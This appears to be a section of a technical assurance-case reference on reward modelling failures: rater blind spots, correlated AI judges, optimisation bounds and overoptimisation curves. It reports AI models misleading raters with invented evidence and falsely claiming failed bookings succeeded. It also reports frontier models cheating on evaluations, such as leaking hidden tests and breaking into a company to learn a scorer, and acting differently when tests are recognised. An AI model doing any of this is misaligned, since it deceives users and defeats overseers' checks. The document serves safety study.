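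The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not help. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm an exact model of the rater's beliefs. The algorithm then found the best policy in three of four test cases, but in the case above its policy still hid the error. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were switched off, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function could assign a huge bonus to success with hidden errors, and a matching penalty to ordinary success, without changing any of the rater's preferences.

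These are tiny environments with a simulated rater, and they show what can happen, not how often. There is a little evidence from human raters. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do its work. Their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the majority recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. The study was small and deliberately difficult, but a developer who rewards an agent for following a procedure should check whether the raters can see the procedure.

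### Raters who see the answer but cannot check it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on unchecked harm, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the story answers, giving them three minutes for each. They also hired ten students to judge the programs, who had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. For 250 questions per task, the raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

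| Set-up | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The story model had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test that the raters wrote. (The programming reward was not a learned one. It checked whether a program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate what raters do.)

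These numbers need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original paper's code and found that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The policy saw such short extracts that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. This meant it could hardly learn to answer correctly, and persuasion was the main way to raise its score. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

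Chandna and colleagues then reran the set-up with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return, so the original effect was fragile. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups. They say Wen's team regarded the limited information as part of the design.

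An assurance case should therefore not cite Wen's percentages as the rate at which ordinary RLHF misleads people. They show how raters fare when the reward cannot distinguish true answers from false ones and the policy mostly cannot find the true ones. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, so the defeater still applies, but the evidence about its size is weaker. Their work also suggests a simple check, before any run, that the policy, the reward model and the raters all have enough information to work out the right answer.

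*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a more recent study, measured the human weakness without training a model to exploit it. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. They were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. A developer who keeps only the labels that raters feel sure about therefore can't assume that C1 holds for those labels.

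The problem may grow as AI systems do more specialised work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research is likely to contain errors that differ from the ones people make, and that reviewers have less practice spotting them. It also argues that training on human feedback selects for work that appears correct.

### When people reward the wrong thing

Evaluators can judge badly even when they have the information they need. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made replies more agreeable and less truthful, a problem also seen in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

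End users may be worse judges than paid raters because they have a stake in the answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The simulated users asked for emotional support, political opinions, help with a booking or advice about a risky action. Some users seeking emotional support wanted encouragement for drug use or violence, and the model learned to provide it.

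The booking conversations combined a bad preference with hidden harm. The booking tool always failed, users couldn't see the failure, and they gave low ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model began claiming that bookings had succeeded or talking users out of their trips.

Williams and colleagues also ran the emotional-support training with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. If it gave dangerous encouragement to all of those users, 200 conversations in 10,000 would be harmful, but a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none. The model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

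The obvious remedies didn't work well. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the policy then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

The users in these experiments were prompted language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They also note that a policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. The 2% result is therefore most relevant to a developer who trains on ratings from its own users.

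### Graders that share the policy's mistakes

An AI grader can make the same mistakes as the policy it grades, even though it doesn't get tired or have a personal stake in the outcome. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer itself. In the paper's tests, graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. Developers often build the grader and the policy from related models, so the two may share errors before training begins.

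AI graders on a panel tend to make the same mistakes, as reward models in an ensemble do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier judges were more accurate than weaker ones on a standard benchmark but were worth only 1.9 independent votes. Adding five weaker open-weight judges raised that to 3.8. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

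Training pushes the policy towards the errors that its graders accept. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. The judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% afterwards, while accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. A panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though every judge had to accept an answer for it to pass.

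Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. If $a$ is the policy's true accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then the judge overstates accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

A policy that is usually right leaves little room for inflation. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was about 9 points.

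An AI judge can also do damage by being too strict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs that taught small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one set-up, the 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that the model had answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. In one case it gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being right, but its threshold for acceptance was about 98%. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of unseen questions about former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

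To test the cause, they used a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. The model refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorised it for that question, and the effect hardly spread to others. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the lost category, and a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss. Yue and Vance studied needless refusals, not dangerous advice, but their result is a reason to test judges on each kind of request separately.

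### Testing the judges against known answers

The most direct way to discharge these defeaters is to test the judges on cases where experts already know the answer. Zhou's hidden answer key is a good example, because neither the judge nor the training process used it. A developer should repeat the audit on the trained policy's replies, since Zhou's judge accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. For a related reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pairing of model and judge separately.

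An expert audit of this kind is strong evidence about unchecked harm on the audited tasks. It doesn't rule out the possibility that judges who do well on problems with known answers may do badly on problems without them, which is also a defeater in the debate sketch. Experts who read the same incomplete log as the raters will also miss any harm that the log omits. Collecting another thousand ordinary labels would help the developer learn what the judges prefer, but not whether they are right.

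A random sample large enough to test C0's limit would still contain only a few harmful replies, so the developer can plant known errors and count how many the judges catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of those ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they noticed a problem, they didn't always act on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

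Those rates would be far too poor for the cleaning assistant. Of a million replies at the limit, 100 would be dangerous. Reviewers would catch 44 of these and wrongly flag about 100,000 safe replies. They could do even worse in practice, because *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and dangerous replies would be much rarer than the planted errors, which accounted for about a quarter of the ratings in the test.

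Planted errors may also be easier to detect than the ones a policy learns. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect on a model trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained model. The developer should therefore plant replies that the policy produced and that experts have confirmed as harmful. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) offers a way to choose among them. Some AI judges accept a lone curly bracket as a correct answer, but training can reinforce that answer only if the policy sometimes writes it. An audit should start with errors that the judge accepts and the policy already produces. Planting still can't test for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, and labelling more unplanted replies won't reveal what the judges missed.

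### Helping the judges or narrowing the claim

A developer can also give judges tools, written critiques of each reply, or a debate between two AI systems. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, while a judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's accepted 1.2%. Used as a training signal, the second judge kept the rate at zero. The method works only where the judge can usually solve the problem itself and two answers either match or don't, so it is poorly suited to cleaning advice, which rarely has one correct wording.

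Even when critiques or debates assist raters, the helper may share the policy's blind spots, or raters may trust it too readily. Collecting more labels with the same helper would repeat its errors. The developer needs to compare assisted raters with unassisted ones, as in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which assigned separate groups to an unassisted baseline and nine forms of AI help with fact-checking. The test should also include subtle, misleading errors, which Wen and colleagues say most studies of assistance leave out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

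To catch hidden harm, judges first need access to what the agent did. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. Even with access, harm may go unchecked if, for example, a rater has three minutes to read a log and the relevant error message is on line 4,000.

If none of this is good enough, the developer can limit C0 to tasks that the judges can check. The cleaning assistant might answer only questions for which raters can look up every combination of chemicals in a safety table. The developer has to choose these tasks by measured accuracy, since raters can be confident and wrong. Zhou's bound is too loose to justify admitting any task on which the policy is already accurate, because 84% accuracy still allows a gap of up to 16 points, which is far too large for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

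A narrower claim is easier to defend, but labels from the checkable tasks provide no evidence about the excluded ones, so the developer must still block those tasks or make a separate case for them. Tasks that evaluators could check may also stop being checkable during training, as when Wen's programs became harder to read. And where a task has a reliable lookup table, a developer could often replace the learned reward with an automatic check.

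## Optimiser strength: when can limited optimisation support the claim?

A developer who cannot fully trust the judges or the reward model can still limit how hard training exploits their mistakes. C4 is the claim that the optimiser and its budget do this well enough. The usual evidence for it is a good record. Suppose the developer trained three earlier versions of the cleaning assistant against version 4 of the reward model, and none of them learned to recommend anything toxic. The next run could still go wrong, for a reason that this reference words as follows:

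```
C4 (limited optimisation): The optimiser and budget keep the policy from
    favouring replies that the reward model misjudges.
    Stronger search (undercutting): Unless this optimiser finds errors in
        the reward model that weaker optimisers missed.
```

An optimiser may be stronger because it compares more replies, trains for longer or starts from a more capable policy. The developer can prove a limit on the damage for some optimisers, but for most they have only measurements from other people's runs.

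### A limit that holds for any reward model

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model can pick a dangerous reply only if the reference policy wrote one among its $n$ replies. If a single reply is of some particular kind with probability $p$, the chance that the selected reply is of that kind is therefore at most

$$1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

Suppose the assistant recommends mixing bleach with glass cleaner once in a million replies, and the reward model is used to choose one of 64 replies. The chance that the chosen reply gives this advice is at most 0.000064, which is within C0's limit of 1 in 10,000. The advice would become that common only if the reward model ranked it above every ordinary reply, and no error in the reward model could make it more common.

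The developer still has to measure $p$, which requires judges who can recognise the harm. C0's limit covers harmful replies of every kind, so with $n = 64$ the reference policy can write at most one harmful reply in 640,000. Supporting a rate that low would take about 1.9 million random replies with none harmful. Testing the selected replies directly would take only about 30,000, but the results would apply only to the reward model that selected them. A measurement of the reference policy holds for any reward model.

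Jessica Taylor arrived at a similar bound with the *quantilizer*, an agent design that limits optimisation. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, illustrates the problem with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their score and samples from the top share $q$. It never chooses an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the trusted distribution does, so an event with probability $p$ under that distribution becomes at most $p/q$ likely. With $q = 1/64$, this is the same limit as for best-of-64. Similarly, if the trusted distribution causes an expected harm of $c$, the quantilizer causes at most $c/q$. If the designer knows nothing else about the harm, no other rule guarantees a better trade-off between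 score and harm.

Limited selection can still achieve a lot. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best of $n$ replies, as scored by the reward model, beats a fresh reply from the reference policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. This limit is 98.5% for $n = 64$, but the model has to generate 64 replies for each one a user sees.

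Developers can avoid generating $n$ replies to every prompt by training the policy to imitate the selected replies, as Meta did with Llama 2. If the imitation were perfect, the bound would still hold after one round. But each further round selects from an already selected policy, which multiplies the bound by $n$ again. After three rounds of best-of-64, the probability of a one-in-a-million reply could rise to as much as 26%. The bound also grows when an agent selects the best of 64 actions at every step. A particular sequence of ten actions can become up to $64^{10}$, or about a billion billion, times more likely. To keep the bound at $n$ for an agent, the developer would have to select among whole runs.

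### Why a KL budget supports less

Most developers use reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n, and report how far the policy moved as a KL divergence. The best-of-n guarantee does not carry over to a policy just because its KL divergence is as small. For example, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most $\log 64 - 63/64$, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), but a policy trained with reinforcement learning that stays within 3.2 nats is not necessarily as safe. Earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound.

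That doesn't follow. Take a policy that gives the glass-cleaner advice with probability $s$ and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy. Its divergence is

$$s\log\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

and no policy can make the advice that likely with a smaller one. With $p$ at one in a million, a divergence of 3.2 allows $s$ to reach about 27%.

| KL divergence | Most that best-of-n allows | Most that any policy within the limit allows |
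|---|---|---|
| 3.2 nats | 0.0064% (n = 64) | about 27% |
| 10 nats | about 6% (n = 60,000) | about 76% |

The gap arises because KL divergence is an average. Giving the advice every time would produce a divergence of 13.8 nats, so giving it about a quarter of the time produces about a quarter of that. Best-of-n limits the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every reply, while a KL budget limits only the average of its logarithm. The budget of 10 in the example of C0 therefore allows an assistant that gives toxic advice to most of its users. Whether training would produce such an assistant depends on the reward model's errors, which C4 was supposed to make less important.

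If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached its exact solution, and all scores lay in a range of width $R$, it would multiply the probability of any reply by at most $e^{R/\beta}$. For scores between 0 and 1, $\beta = 0.24$ gives a factor of about 64, the same limit as best-of-64. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million reply could reach a probability of 2.2%. Training only approximates the exact solution, so a developer who relied on this bound would need a side claim that the approximation is close enough for rare replies, where it is hardest to check.

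The reference policy may also be a poor standard of safe behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference policy that predicts what a trusted person would do. A predictor with limited data has to leave some probability on actions the person would never take, and a capable agent can move towards them without a large KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory to show that the KL limit is in that case unreliable for controlling an advanced agent. They say that current systems are too weak to exhibit this failure precisely, but fine-tuning a language model gave them some evidence that it is relevant.

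### Rare errors of enormous size

A small KL divergence can even be compatible with an unlimited increase in the learned reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the learned reward into the true value of a reply and an error. Their result depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error $X$ is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are so common that

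$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the familiar bell curve.

Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. Errors above 1,000 then affect one reply in a million. A policy that wrote such replies 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 20 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead wrote replies with errors above a million 0.001% of the time, it would gain about the same reward with a divergence of 0.00015. By using rarer replies with larger errors, the policy can make the gain arbitrarily large while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Almost all of its replies are the same as before, so the true value hardly changes.

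Light-tailed errors are much less of a problem. If they are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no ceiling, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence condition does not seem to hold in practice.

Switching to best-of-n would not make a heavy-tailed reward useful. Kwa and colleagues prove, under slightly stronger conditions, that as the minimum score for keeping a reply rises, the average true value of the kept replies falls back to that of the starting policy. The developer would therefore lose most of the benefit of selection, but the bound of $np$ would still limit each kind of harm.

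Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for strings that Starling overrated. Using the best string they found in 1% of replies would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two fairly small models, but a developer would need to repeat the search on the reward model in use.

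A simpler answer is to bound the reward, for example by having a grader score replies from 0 to 1. A bounded error can't be heavy-tailed, so a rare reply can't get a gigantic score. The grader can still make ordinary mistakes within that range, and the optimiser would still prefer the glass-cleaner reply that scored 1 to a sensible one that scored 0.8.

### What the overoptimisation curves can tell a developer

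Without a proof, a developer has to rely on measurements of how real optimisers behave. The classic ones are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judgement. They fitted formulas for the gold score in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

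The constant $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the losses that build up later, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for instance, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, and by a KL divergence of 25 the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

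A developer could use curves like these to set a budget, but only for the optimiser that produced them. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, and it also overoptimised more slowly. In these experiments, a KL penalty gave no better gold score at a given divergence than stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality.

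Aouad and colleagues recently added the amount of preference data. In their model, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A budget much larger than $\log M$ therefore risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one wastes data. The formula for how the gain depends on $M$ was tested by training proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, only about doubles the budget that the data can support and raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

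They varied optimisation strength by selecting or reweighting replies from a fixed policy, and left tests with policy training and human preferences for later work. These curves all show average quality, so a developer who sets the budget at the peak still needs separate evidence that that budget meets C0's limit on rare harm.

### Do more capable policies exploit rewards more?

Gao and colleagues found little sign that larger policies overoptimise a reward model more than smaller ones. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If this held generally, a developer could set a KL limit using a small policy and apply it to a large one.

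Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that optimising a flawed reward can cause sudden failures. They trained agents on four tasks, including traffic control and a simulated epidemic, using nine deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The intended objective was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but above a certain size they learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast and left the waiting passengers stuck. Five of the nine rewards led to a loss of true reward, and in four cases the loss came as an abrupt change in behaviour when the network grew.

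The two results don't directly contradict each other. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of pretrained language model, a factor of five apart, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Pan and colleagues also wrote their reward formulas themselves, so their experiments show how capable agents exploit a wrong reward but not how often a learned reward has such flaws. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately and they think the curves may break down for models that are.

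Recent findings differ on whether larger models hack their rewards more. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak AI grader and saw the same growth in exploitation in all three. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, although a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward design still hacked 11.9% of the time. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which rewarded models for passing tests, found that larger models and those specialised in coding were more vulnerable.

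A likely explanation is that a more capable policy is better both at the task and at exploiting flaws in the reward, and learns whichever gives a high reward more easily. This fits one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, an Atari game in which they rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and measured success by the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the imperfect reward did no harm. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a budget is still safe. The developer needs to know whether the new policy can reach a high reward more easily by doing the task or by exploiting the reward model.

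*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that scores an agent by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It also proves that the right limit on capability prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This supports the idea behind C4, but it is about agents far more capable than a cleaning assistant and doesn't give a budget for a particular run.

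### What happens when training continues

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence of what happens to a learned reward under longer training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, with an AI grader that checked each answer against a rubric. At regular checkpoints, they had three stronger AI judges check the criteria that the grader had newly accepted, and calculated the share that all three rejected. With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

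On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. The same number of training steps can therefore be too many for one grader and acceptable for another, so a budget set for one reward model cannot be assumed to hold for another, just as it cannot be assumed to hold for a different optimiser. The reference judges in this study were also AI systems, which may share blind spots with the graders.

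Mahmoud and colleagues offer a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They compare the probability the policy assigns to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores, while the grader's own scores kept rising. A developer could end a run when the difference stops shrinking, but this signal, like the gold score, tracks average quality and could miss a rare hack.

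Exploitation can appear suddenly. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models learning mathematics from learned graders that didn't check the format of an answer. With a grader that judged the outcome, training went smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed. The policies had learned to follow a failed solution with a different problem that they could solve, and the grader gave the whole response full marks. A developer who had tried the set-up for 300 steps would have seen nothing wrong. Two other graders, which judged the reasoning step by step, failed the same way within 100 steps. Rules about the format, such as allowing only one final answer, closed this loophole.

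A tight enough budget can make C4 true by preventing useful learning, which defeats the purpose of the run. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned to code with a checker that accepted a test function written by the model itself, provided it ran without an error. Without any restraint, the hacking rate reached 49.8%. A heavier KL penalty reduced it, but largely by preventing useful learning as well, so accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. The developer would do better to fix the reward, and the paper's own method suppressed the hacking while keeping the gain in accuracy.

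### Cheating by the most capable models

In June 2026, the research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's standard software tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

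The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Counting the cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving those attempts out gave 71, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, and METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

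In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

These events bear on C4 only indirectly. The models exploited tests and computer systems, and METR's post does not show what rewards produced the behaviour. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the cause. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. But this too is evidence about behaviour in test environments and does not measure how often policies find errors in a learned reward.

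The incidents weaken the argument from a good record. Three earlier policies may not have exploited the reward model's flaws because they couldn't find them, and current models can evidently find flaws that developers overlooked in their scoring systems. The stronger-search defeater is therefore a realistic doubt about any run with a new frontier model, even if nobody can yet say how large it is.

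### Reopening the defeater after a capability increase

An answer to this defeater is good only for the optimiser that the developer tested, so the assurance case should record the conditions along with the evidence. An entry for the cleaning assistant might look like this, with invented details:

```
Stronger search (undercutting)  [Discharged under these conditions]
    Evidence: A sandboxed run went to twice the planned number of steps.
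        Experts checked 30,000 replies at the planned end and another
        30,000 at the final step, and found none that were harmful.
    Conditions: March policy, reward model 4, β = 0.1, KL budget 10,
        no tools
    Reopen if: any condition changes, or the policy passes a capability
        test that it failed throughout the sandboxed run.
```

The sandboxed run continues past the planned end because a collapse like the one in *ScalePRM* comes without warning. A good result at step 400 would be much less reassuring if the policy collapsed at step 410. The capability test is included because training can make a policy more capable partway through a run, even when the developer hasn't deliberately changed anything.

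If the developer then replaces the March policy with a more capable one from June, the defeater reopens and C4 loses its support, even though the reward model and the budget haven't changed. The work needed to restore that support depends on the original evidence. The bound for best-of-n doesn't depend on capability, so the developer only has to measure how often the June policy writes harmful replies before selection. Evidence from a training run is harder to carry over, because no published result converts a safe budget for one policy into a safe budget for another. The developer would have to repeat the sandboxed run, or start with a much smaller budget and extend it in stages, checking each extension because Pan and colleagues found that behaviour can change abruptly.

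A check that finds few visible problems in the June policy also needs more scrutiny than the same result for the March policy. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer visible problems, because the models may have learned to evade detection. The checks on a more capable policy should therefore include some that it could not have encountered in training.

The trigger depends on how the developer measures capability. On METR's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11 hours if its exploits count as failures and 270 hours if they count as successes. An evaluator who wants to know how much honest work a model can do has good reason to count them as failures. For this trigger, the developer should count them as successes, because the ability to exploit a scoring system is what would make the old evidence for C4 out of date.

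## How training can invalidate the evidence collected about it

METR could not say how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was because the model's cheating had invalidated the results. Training can invalidate a developer's own evidence in similar ways, and the first half of C5 is the claim that this hasn't happened. A developer could have sound judges, an accurate reward model and a modest budget, and still misjudge how the training run went.

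This reference words the main defeaters as follows:

```
C5 (valid evidence, timely warning): Training leaves the evidence for the
    other claims valid, and monitoring reveals a failure in time to stop.
    Spread (undercutting): Unless the policy carries what it learned from
        reward hacking into tasks that the developer did not test.
    Graded reasoning (undermining): But training has changed what the
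        policy writes in the reasoning that the monitor reads.
    Recognised tests (undercutting): Unless the policy behaves differently
        when it recognises a test.
```

Suppose the cleaning assistant has learned to claim that it checked a product label when it hasn't. The developer tests it only on cleaning questions, so they miss that it now makes the same claim about medicine labels. A monitor reads the assistant's reasoning, which used to mention the skipped check but no longer does. The developer then tests the assistant with a label that won't open. The assistant recognises that this is a test and reports the failure.

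### Hacking that spreads to other tasks

Training examples rarely determine exactly what a model learns from them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a policy that earns reward by exploiting a broken test might learn to exploit that one test, to exploit any grader, or to disregard what people want. The policy earns the same reward in training whichever of these it learns, but it behaves very differently afterwards.

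The broadest kind of spread is called *emergent misalignment*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues that made it famous in 2025. They trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in general. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and its ideas for making money all involved theft or violence. That experiment trained the bad behaviour directly, but in November 2025 Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect.

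A later experiment at Anthropic found that cheating spread less widely to other kinds of misbehaviour. In August 2026, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The concern was that malformed or impossible tasks mainly teach a model to cheat. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. However, the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader visible.

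A model that misbehaves only when it sees signs of grading is in some ways harder to handle in an assurance case than one that misbehaves everywhere. Hacker Opus would have passed a standard safety test that showed no sign of a grader. A developer would have found the problem only by asking the same questions with the grading made obvious. Nobody knows exactly which cues trigger the behaviour, either. A coding agent in ordinary use often has to pass a set of tests, and the cleaning assistant might treat a thumbs-up button as a grader.

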